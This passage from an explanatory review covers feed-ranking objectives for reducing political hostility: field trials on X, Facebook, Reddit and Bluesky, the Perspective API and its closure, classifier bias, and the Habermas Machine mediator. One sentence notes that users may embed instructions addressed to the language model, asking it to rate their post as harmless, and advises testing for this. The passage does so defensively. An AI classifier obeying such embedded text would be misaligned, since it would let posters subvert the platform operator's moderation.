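The 2024 version reports no significant effects on engagement. People with reduced exposure spent 42.2 minutes a day with their feed open, against 46.8 in the control group, and liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, against 5.0%. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, however, reports that the group with reduced exposure spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A 10% loss of time would matter to a company, and the experiment was too small to rule one out.

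Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the altered feeds ended, so the extra warmth could have faded within a week, as it does after most short treatments. A seven-day experiment also can't show whether the effect of a permanent change would grow, hold steady or wear off. The study took place during a presidential campaign. It had no chronological feed for comparison, so it is still unknown whether the rubric does better than time order on a real feed.

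### Moving good comments up

A classifier can also look for qualities worth promoting. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) tested three such qualities on reader comments from *The New York Times*. The paper counts a comment as constructive if it makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect, as curious if it tries to clarify or asks a question in order to understand, and as a personal story if it recounts something that happened to the writer or someone the writer knows.

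The researchers trained a model for each quality on thousands of comments, each labeled by 3 to 10 people. On unseen comments, the models' AUCs were 0.86 for constructiveness, 0.87 for curiosity and 0.96 for personal stories. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random comment with the quality higher than a random comment without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

They then showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. A control group saw comments in the site's own order, and each of the other groups saw the ten comments that ranked highest on one of the qualities. These are the average ratings for the political piece.

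| Readers' rating | Site's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 (not significant) |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

Personal stories made no significant difference under the political piece, where some readers found them emotional or biased. Under the restaurant guide, where a story about a meal is useful information, they made the comments seem more informative. Curiosity didn't help under the restaurant guide, and one reader complained that nobody was giving any information. A platform that favors the same quality on every subject will probably favor the wrong one on some subjects.

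Saltz and colleagues asked how favorable the commenters seemed toward each party's voters, which measures impressions of a comment section rather than feelings about the other party. Only ranking by constructiveness had a significant effect, making the commenters seem friendlier to Republicans. The study used a single political article, so the results may partly reflect that article. Reranking also changes what a newcomer expects without changing who is in the discussion, so commenters who write hostile replies can still answer the newcomer's first post.

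### Perspective's attributes and its closure

Saltz and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit whose Perspective API has been the most widely used classifier of this kind. A website or researcher sends it a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for each requested attribute. The main attributes are negative: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's positive classifiers, including the three above, were experimental. Saltz and colleagues also explored compassion, nuance, similarity and respect, but chose the three that performed best at the time. Stray and colleagues' trial used Perspective scores in two of its feeds.

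Toxicity and partisan hostility are different things. A post that courteously argues that the losing side should ignore an election result is antidemocratic but not rude. A football fan who swears may be rude without saying anything political. A designer who wants to reduce hostility between parties but uses a toxicity score because it is available is measuring something else.

Perspective still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will run only until December 31 and that the company will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February.

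*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API and assessed some possible replacements. Detoxify, an open model, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let operators write their own definition in a prompt, but operators then have to work out that definition themselves. The review found no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where it applies.

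### Errors by context, dialect and party

Perspective did poorly in a test, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, that compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Its F1 score was 0.33 at the best threshold. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. A classifier would score 0.33 if, for example, it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right.

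Many errors arise because the model isn't given information about who wrote a text, to whom or in reply to what. Perspective has flagged people who were arguing against hate, and members of minorities who were using a reclaimed slur among themselves. It has also missed hatred that can only be recognized with background knowledge. A model that interprets irony literally would similarly count "Sure, let's jail every journalist, that always ends well" as support for an undemocratic practice, although the comment mocks it. Current language models interpret text far better than GPT-3.5 did, but they can't use context that the system doesn't give them.

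Other errors depend on the writer's identity or language. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Because Jigsaw didn't document who had labeled the training data or how, outsiders could measure these differences but not explain them. On a political feed, such errors would make some groups' arguments harder to find than others'.

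Differences between parties are harder to interpret, because flag rates alone can't show whether the classifier is biased or the feeds differ. In the X experiment, the classifier flagged 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats'. If careful human raters would have flagged the same shares, the classifier was fair and the feeds differed. If they would have flagged 29% in both, the classifier was wrongly demoting about 5 in every 100 political posts that Republicans saw.

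### Anger about real wrongdoing

A post might say, "The governor's party closed half the polling places in our county to stop us voting. I will never trust anyone who still supports them." It expresses dislike of opponents, distrust and a wish to avoid them. GPT-3.5 could also count it as a biased evaluation of facts, because the prompt for that factor covered discussing a controversial issue from a political stance. Four factors are enough for the system to demote the post, even though its author is defending the right to vote.

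This may be common. Piccardi and colleagues found that the same four factors tended to appear together, so an angry post could cross the threshold without supporting violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates. The score also depends only on the text, so it would be the same whether the governor's party had closed the polling places or the post's author had made that up.

The problem would be worse in a country whose government had stolen an election. The X prompts include challenging the legitimacy of election results among undemocratic practices, so a model following them could demote the opposition's accurate complaints. All the experiments with this rubric were run in the United States. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues set out to count how many demoted posts described real wrongdoing.

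Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend balancing several values instead of minimizing one. A designer could drop the factors that cover ordinary advocacy and require at least one of the more serious ones, such as support for violence. A designer could also demote insults aimed at a party's voters but not accusations about what its officials did. Either rule would let more hostility through, and nobody has tested whether it would still produce the two-point effect. In an exploratory analysis of the X data, the factors that best predicted colder feelings were partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts, so the narrower rubric might leave out some of the content that matters most.

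### What an operator should check

Jia and colleagues advise platforms to rank a feed using human labels and test it with real users before automating the labeling. If accurate labels don't improve the outcome, a model that copies them won't either. The platform then needs to compare the model's labels with human labels on its own posts, because a result from Facebook in 2023 may not hold for another site or year. The 2024 version of the X study, for example, cites Jia and colleagues' comparison to support its GPT-3.5 labels, although that comparison used longer prompts and a three-point scale.

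The human raters should include supporters of each party and speakers of the dialects the platform's users write in. An operator should ask for separate results on each factor and compare them with those of a program that never flags anything. It should also ask how often the model flags harmless posts from each group. If that rate is about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 380 harmless posts per group, more than Jia and colleagues' entire test set. An easier way to check for party bias is to swap the party names in a few hundred posts and see whether the scores change.

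Any threshold must suit the real mix of posts. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score $s$ is the probability of toxicity in such a mix, then the probability in a forum where a share $\pi$ of comments is toxic is

$$p = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 5% of comments are toxic, a comment with a score of 0.8 has only a 17% probability of being toxic. An operator who removed every comment scoring above 0.8, believing each was at least 80% likely to be toxic, would delete many comments that aren't. Sorting by the score alone avoids this mistake, because correcting the scores for the share of toxic comments never changes their order.

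Operators also need a fixed version of the model and a fixed set of posts to score again after every change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a public changelog, and when researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A platform that used Perspective to track toxicity could have reported that its users' posts had become much less toxic when only the model had changed.

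People will tailor their posts to the classifier once it affects their reach. Some will learn to express the same contempt in politer words. Others may add text addressed to the language model, such as an instruction to rate the post as harmless. The test set should include posts with such text.

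## Two long field trials that compared several objectives

Piccardi and colleagues tested one rubric on X for a week. Two other American trials ran for months around the 2024 presidential election and compared several objectives. Stray and colleagues altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of more than 9,000 people. Brady and colleagues built three complete feeds for 2,000 party supporters on Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026).

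### Five ways to alter a feed

Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics helped pick three winners. The organizers added two algorithms of their own, built on Jigsaw's Perspective classifiers. When a participant opened a page, a browser extension sent the first posts or comments, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list after half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

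The Uprank Bridging arm reordered posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity (a shared interest or outlook), compassion, respect and curiosity. Another arm, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for undesirable qualities:

$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

$B$ is the average of the six scores above. $P$ is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. $T$ is the average of toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat.

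Suppose one commenter writes that her insurance premium has doubled and that the crooks who voted for the bill don't care whether she lives. Another asks how the bill treats self-employed people. The scores below are invented.

| Comment | $B$ | $P$ | $T$ | Uprank Bridging | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry story | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Question | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

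If only good qualities count, the angry story ranks first because it is personal and gives reasons. Adding the penalties puts the question first. Both arms moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50, but neither added or removed any posts.

The other three arms changed which posts appeared in the main feed and left comments alone:

- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics or social issues with others that both parties' supporters would probably like. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, guessed from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both.
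- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also used posts in which a source the participant tends to agree with took a position the participant rejects, or the reverse.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable, up to 15% of what a participant saw in a day. It removed nothing, and it chose news that resembled the posts already in the participant's feed.

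Nobody systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's predictions against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans. The Diverse Approval arm therefore tested predicted approval, a weaker signal than the actual ratings that Community Notes uses. During the arm's first six weeks, the team also changed the pool of news sources, the maximum age of posts and the minimum share of political content.

### Who took part, and for how long

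More than 250,000 people started the screening survey. To qualify, they had to use Chrome on a computer and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. About 62% of the final sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

Stray and colleagues give their sample as 9,386 people, but the group sizes in their main table add up to 9,709. The larger figure counts everyone who supplied data through the extension, and the smaller one counts those who also completed the first survey. (Their account of recruitment starts from 9,701 people instead of 9,709, and they don't explain the difference of eight.)

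The polarization estimate depends on even fewer people. It compares each person's answers before and after the feed changed, so it can use only participants who answered a later survey as well as the first. About 53% did, which leaves roughly 5,000 people.

The trial collected data for six months, but participants had altered feeds for less than that before the last survey in mid-January 2025. The two Perspective arms began on September 6, about four months before that survey. The other three began in early October on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook. Around January 12, a fault stopped the Challenging Stereotypes arm from processing new posts, so some of its participants were getting old posts when they answered the final survey.

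### A small fall in polarization

The table shows each arm's effect on the trial's index of affective polarization. The 95% intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Arm | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
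| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

An effect of 0.027 SD is very small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed was less polarized than about 51% of the control group.

Only the top two arms had a significant effect on their own, and their intervals overlap heavily with the others'. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the trial was too small to tell the arms apart. The trial gives a designer little reason to choose news over diverse approval. The gap between the two Perspective arms suggests that demoting toxic posts matters as well as promoting good ones, but that gap could be chance.

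The 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap is less certain than the fall in the index. Its interval runs from about −3.0 to 0.1, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The two parts of the change, warming toward the other party (0.025 SD) and cooling toward one's own (0.028 SD), are not individually significant at that level either.

Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is significant at the 5% level. The increase was clearest in the arm that combined bridging with demotion of toxic posts. The researchers had listed trust as a secondary outcome, so this result deserves a little less weight than a primary one.

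The trial found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much opponents support it. The interval for support for violence runs from −0.015 to 0.055 SD, which makes even a small reduction unlikely. The interval for news knowledge is wider, from −0.11 to 0.07 SD, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. Knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among Republicans, but this was one of many comparisons between subgroups, so it may be due to chance.

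### Could the result be chance?

In their preregistration, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues listed ten primary outcomes. The published analysis mentions no correction for testing so many. If the altered feeds had no effect on anything and the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, so a result here would need a p-value below 0.005. The pooled polarization result (p of about 0.02) would miss that threshold, but the trial's finding that altered feeds made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse (p of about 0.002) would meet it.

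That correction may be too strict here. Four of the five algorithms aimed at polarization, so it is reasonable to treat polarization as the trial's main question and test it alone. The agreement in direction among all five estimates is weaker support than it seems, because the arms share a control group. If that group was unusually polarized by chance, every algorithm would appear to reduce polarization. Piccardi and colleagues' result is better support because it came from different participants. The altered feeds probably did reduce polarization, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.05 SD.

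The trial could alter feeds only on computers. Participants still saw the platforms' usual feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, so the algorithms might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them everywhere. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the effect was only 0.015 SD and not statistically significant. The benefit may have come largely through X, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

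Jigsaw helped pay for the two Perspective arms, and its staff built the classifiers and co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and preregistration limit how much this could bias the results, and the team published a weak result for one of the two arms. Once Perspective closes, a platform that wants to copy the arm with the penalties will have to find or train its own classifiers for about 15 qualities.

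### Adding news by hand and by algorithm

The Add News result has a precedent in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), in which Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets that leaned against their own views. Stray and colleagues put the resulting fall in affective polarization at 0.03 SD, or 0.96 thermometer points. A referee in the peer review file for Brady and colleagues' trial gives a range of 0.03 to 0.06 SD, from a sample of 17,635. The Add News estimate of 0.044 SD is consistent with both.

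The treatments differed, however. Levy's participants got news from the other side by design. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, but then picked those most similar to each person's existing feed, without trying to keep that balance. A conservative whose feed was full of conservative posts might have received mostly right-leaning news.

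The researchers had not yet analyzed the text of the posts when they published, so nobody knows how much opposing news people saw. Add News could have worked by exposing people to the other side, by diluting angrier posts with calmer ones, or in some other way. It probably didn't work by informing people, because its participants knew no more about recent events than the control group.

The arm still appeals to designers because it needs no definition of hostility and no model to detect it. It does require a list of acceptable news outlets, which a platform would have to defend to users who distrust the services that rated the outlets.

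### Time spent and reported experience

The table shows how each arm changed participants' active time on each site, in minutes per day. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Arm | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | 0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | 0.36* | −0.14 | 0.06 |
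| Add News | −0.38* | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | 0.06 | −0.51* | 0.01 | −0.30* |

These changes are about half a minute or less, but participants averaged only about 3 minutes a day on X and 5.5 on Facebook through the extension. On X, the gain of 0.48 minutes is therefore about 16% and the loss of 0.51 minutes about 17%. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge organizers say they don't know why most arms gained time on X and lost it on Facebook.

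Stray and colleagues report, for all arms combined, a loss of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.32 on X. These figures nearly match their separate results for the two Perspective arms combined, but a plain average of the five arms gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X. The likely reason is that their model compares people who are the same number of days past their start date, and they gave the control group the start date of the two Perspective arms, which began first. The other three arms would then have had no matching controls. The reported gain on X is probably a finding about the Perspective arms, and it does not apply to Diverse Approval.

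The experience measure was an index of survey answers about whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The index worsened by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). Of the five arms, only the one that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones detectably reduced polarization without a significant effect on experience.

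The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting a person's views can be unpleasant, and that both arms may have displaced posts people valued. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which pushed some posts down but deleted none. The team couldn't test the algorithms on users and refine them first, as a company would, so some of the damage might be avoidable.

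### Three complete feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders write entire feeds, so Brady and colleagues could choose every step of the ranking, whereas a browser extension has to work with whatever the platform sends. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks. *Nature* had the design reviewed before the trial began, when the team could still change it.

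Brady and colleagues describe their chronological feed as a sample of posts from all of Bluesky, so unlike a typical chronological feed, it apparently wasn't limited to accounts the user followed. The engagement feed took the most popular posts of the past day and week and selected those most similar to posts the user had liked.

The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity," also started from predicted engagement but adjusted the ranking of political and social posts. It ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher. It also lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which about the top 1% of accounts do. The count restarted every day. The formula does not measure how extreme anyone's opinions are, despite the feed's name. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes the aim as reducing the influence of the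 loudest users.

The adjustment can be gentle. In a pilot, the researchers scored posts by

$$S = \ln(\text{likes}) \times \frac{0.965\,t + 1.02\,c}{t + c}$$

where $t$ and $c$ are the probabilities that a post is toxic and constructive. Take a constructive post with 1,000 likes ($t = 0.1$, $c = 0.9$) and a toxic one ($t = 0.9$, $c = 0.1$). The toxic post needs about 1,370 likes to tie. In the pilot, 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts were toxic, compared with 2.8% of the top 250 under this formula and 2.9% of all posts. The formula for the trial itself added the penalty for frequent posters, and its weights may have been different.

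Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their feed and 1,475 took part in enough weeks for the analysis. Depending on the feed, 17% to 22% of those who opened it dropped out, and the differences between feeds were not significant.

### What the three feeds showed

The chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky. The engagement feed contained considerably more posts that were emotional, moralizing or about social groups, and the diversified feed fell in between. According to Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper, the engagement feed had 5.1% more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more after it. The diversified feed had about 6% to 7% less of it than the engagement feed. The engagement feed also had 13% to 17% more toxic content than the chronological feed. These percentages are second-hand, but the order of the feeds matches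 Brady and colleagues' own description.

Posts from accounts the user didn't follow were the main source of toxicity. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. A designer who wants less toxic material could therefore start by being more selective about which strangers' posts to recommend, which also interferes less with users' own choices.

The diversified feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded constructive posts. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts that Perspective classed as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. The diversified feed also demoted frequent posters, who wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones. Combining sensible rules can work against one of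 the goals they were meant to serve, and the team discovered this only by measuring what the feed delivered.

The original classifier for posts about social groups agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, below the team's minimum of 70%. The team then reclassified every post with a language model that agreed with the coders 80% of the time.

### What people thought others would accept

The trial's main question was whether ranking distorts people's sense of what is normal in political talk. Each week, participants estimated how common various kinds of posts were on Bluesky and how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. They also said how acceptable they found such posts themselves, so the researchers could check the second estimate against participants' own views.

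People with the engagement feed underestimated how acceptable others found toxic political posts, although a feed full of outrage might be expected to make outrage look acceptable. The table shows the approximate errors before the election, adjusted for how often people logged in. A positive number is an overestimate, and all scales cover 100 points.

| Feed | Others' acceptance of toxic political posts | Share of posts that are toxic | Share of posts that are political |
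|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | +2 | +33 | +37 |
| Engagement | −3 | +29 | +33 |
| Diversified | 0 | +31 | +33 |

The gap of about 5 points between the engagement and chronological feeds in the first column is statistically significant (95% interval 2.2 to 8.3) and persisted after the election. People with the engagement feed also found toxic posts about 4 points less acceptable themselves. Seeing more of these posts may have put people off them, and they may have assumed others felt the same way. Before the election, people's estimates of what others would accept were 3.4 points higher with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, which brought them close to the true figure. After the election, the difference was about the same size but no longer significant.

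Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer wants. The diversified feed gave people a more accurate idea of how tolerant others were of toxic posts, which people with the engagement feed underestimated. Someone who underestimates that tolerance may be more careful about what they post, so a designer who wants civility might prefer that people underestimate it.

People on every feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 30 points, though part of this error may come from a mismatch in definitions. The survey asked about toxic political content likely to create conflict between groups, while the researchers counted posts that a classifier flagged. The comparison between feeds is safer, and the engagement feed's users made slightly smaller errors before the election. Brady and colleagues describe these users' lower scores as reduced accuracy, but a positive score is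 an overestimate, so a fall from 33 to 29 brings people closer to the truth. The diversified feed did not significantly change estimates of how common any type of post was, compared with the engagement feed.

### Perceived dislike, behavior and enjoyment

Participants also rated how much each party's supporters dislike the other's. According to Giglietto's notes, after the election, users of the engagement feed rated the other party's dislike of theirs about 4.5 points higher than users of the chronological feed did, and their own party's dislike of the other about 3.5 points higher. The diversified feed did not significantly reduce perceived dislike. The higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since real hostility may have been greater than users of the chronological feed thought.

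The engagement feed had no clear effect on participants' own attitudes. A measure that combined distance from the other party, aversion to it and moral condemnation of it rose slightly, but not significantly. Positions on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care became no more extreme. The average difference in extremity between the engagement and chronological feeds was less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

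The evidence on behavior depends on the statistical model. The main models showed no significant effect of any feed on how often people liked, shared or replied to hostile or toxic posts. In another set of models, reported in the supplement, people with the engagement feed interacted with toxic posts less than people with the chronological feed, by 1.6 percentage points, and with posts about social groups more, by 0.5 points. Very few participants interacted with toxic posts, so a few heavy users could have skewed the results. Neither set of models showed that the diversified feed reduced interaction with toxic posts compared with the engagement feed.

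Northwestern University reports that the redesign did not hurt people's overall experience of Bluesky. According to Giglietto's notes, the engagement feed lowered enjoyment of the platform after the election while the diversified feed preserved it, although people found the diversified feed's posts slightly less enjoyable. Participants logged in about equally often each week with all three feeds, but this is weak evidence of whether users would stay, because the researchers required them to log in twice a day.

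The diversified feed combined three changes, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The trial also provides little evidence for choosing that feed over a chronological one. Hostile material was even rarer in the chronological feed, and the engagement feed's poor results came from a comparison with that feed.

### How far the two trials agree

The most successful ranking method in Stray and colleagues' trial closely resembles Brady and colleagues' diversified feed. Both used Perspective to find constructive posts to promote and toxic posts to demote. Neither drove people away, though the evidence for this is much stronger in Stray and colleagues' trial, where participants could use the sites as much or as little as they liked.

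In both trials, people's beliefs about others were also hard to correct. Stray and colleagues' feeds did not change what participants thought their opponents believed about violence, and the diversified feed did not change people's estimates of how common toxic posts were. A few months of better posts may be too little to overturn impressions that people have formed over years and also get from television and friends.

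Stray and colleagues found that a toxicity-demoting feed affected hostility and Brady and colleagues did not, but they measured different outcomes. Stray and colleagues' index measures how participants feel about each party, while Brady and colleagues' main measure is how participants think the parties feel about each other. A Democrat could come to like Republicans more and still believe that Republicans can't stand Democrats. Brady and colleagues' trial, on Bluesky, was also much smaller. According to Giglietto's notes, it was designed to detect effects of 0.20 SD, almost five times the 0.042 SD that Stray and colleagues found for the similar arm, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size.

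The trials also used different baseline feeds. Stray and colleagues compared their arms with the platforms' real algorithms, while Brady and colleagues used an engagement feed they had written themselves. A company's algorithm draws on far more data and signals, some of which already push toxic posts down. A change that reduced hostile content by 6% relative to Brady and colleagues' engagement feed might therefore not reduce it by 6% on X.

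Reports of users' experience conflict for a similar reason. The index that worsened in Stray and colleagues' trial is based partly on questions about upsetting or harmful posts, while the Bluesky surveys measured whether people enjoyed the platform and looked forward to using it. People can enjoy a site where they regularly see posts they consider bad for the world.

Neither trial compared all the main candidates. Stray and colleagues did not test a chronological feed, and Brady and colleagues tested neither diverse approval nor added news. We therefore still don't know whether the two most promising arms on Facebook, X and Reddit would reduce polarization more than showing the newest posts first.

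## Objectives for AI facilitators of group discussion

The field trials on Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky changed what participants read but not what other people wrote. An AI facilitator works inside a conversation, so anything it does to one member also changes what the others hear and respond to. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the core of governing a discussion as "who says what when" and compares the algorithms that decide this to a parliament's rules of order.

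An AI facilitator chooses whom to prompt, which points to repeat, and what to propose, rather than sorting posts. Suppose five neighbors are discussing a plan for a six-story apartment building. Three support it, one objects to the traffic, and one has said nothing. The facilitator could invite the quiet neighbor to speak, restate the objection, or ask whether everyone could accept four stories. Any of these might change what the group decides.

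### Six candidate objectives

| Objective | A way to measure it | How a facilitator could score well and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How close members' positions are at the end | Members give in to get the discussion over with |
| Equal participation | The spread of turns or speaking time | A quiet member speaks but nobody responds |
| Coverage of arguments | The share of a prepared list that came up | Members hear every argument and consider none |
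| Quality of reasoning | Ratings of whether members give reasons and answer each other | Articulate members score best whatever they say |
| Satisfaction | Survey ratings, or a choice between facilitators | Members enjoy a discussion that achieves nothing |
| Neutrality about the result | Decisions with the facilitator compared with decisions without it | The facilitator does nothing |

These objectives compete for discussion time. If the neighbors settle on four stories after two minutes, a facilitator that maximizes agreement should stop there. One that maximizes coverage should ask about rents, which nobody has mentioned, even though the question might undo the agreement. Neutrality works better as a limit on the other objectives than as a goal, because a facilitator could be perfectly neutral by saying nothing.

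### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a whole group will endorse. The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. Members communicated only through the system, which handled a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 in six steps:

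1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It repeated the process to produce a few winning statements.
5. Members ranked these statements themselves and wrote critiques of the one that came first.
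6. The system drafted revised statements using the critiques. Members ranked those too, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two don't.

| Draft | Rank given by the three supporters | Rank given by the two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A: Lower the age to 16 | 1 | 3 |
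| B: Try it in local elections first | 2 | 2 |
| C: Keep the age at 18 | 3 | 1 |

Draft A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though two members rank it last. Draft B would win under a rule that selects the draft whose lowest ranking from any member is highest.

The Schulze method does solve another problem, the vote-splitting that occurs when language models write many near-copies. If the three supporters each put a slightly different version of A first, C would win a simple count of first choices with two votes. But C would lose every one-to-one comparison, so the Schulze method rejects it.

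*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) points out that a designer could change the election rule to give minorities more influence. A predecessor of the system tried rules ranging from average approval to the approval of the most dissenting member. Those rules use the predicted strength of each preference, so a member might gain more influence by exaggerating than they could under a rule that uses only rankings.

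### What the Habermas Machine achieved

In 75 of the groups, one person acted as mediator and competed with the machine. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

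Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of discussions. That might have been only because they had put work into it, so the researchers gave 245 new participants revisions written with or without the members' critiques. The new participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

To measure agreement, the researchers took the difference between the numbers on each side of the question as a share of the group:

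$$G = 100 \times \frac{|n_{agree} - n_{disagree}|}{n}$$

A three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so the rise equals about one net switch in every five discussions. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's written opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The mediated procedure therefore did more than expose people to other views, but this comparison doesn't show that it works better than ordinary conversation, because people in the comparison group couldn't talk to each other either. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation more than from AI.

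The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. Groups that saw more statements leaning toward "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is some evidence of neutrality, though the test covered only each statement's position, not which facts or reasons it emphasized.

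### What followed

The Habermas Machine was built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In the original tests it outperformed a prompted version of the larger, newer Gemini 1.5 Pro because its makers had trained it for the task. Current models are far more capable than either, so that comparison is a poor guide to whether a developer still needs special training data.

Later work has mostly tried to extend the design. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at each level. The proposal still needs testing with real groups, and the researchers warn that maximizing endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements.

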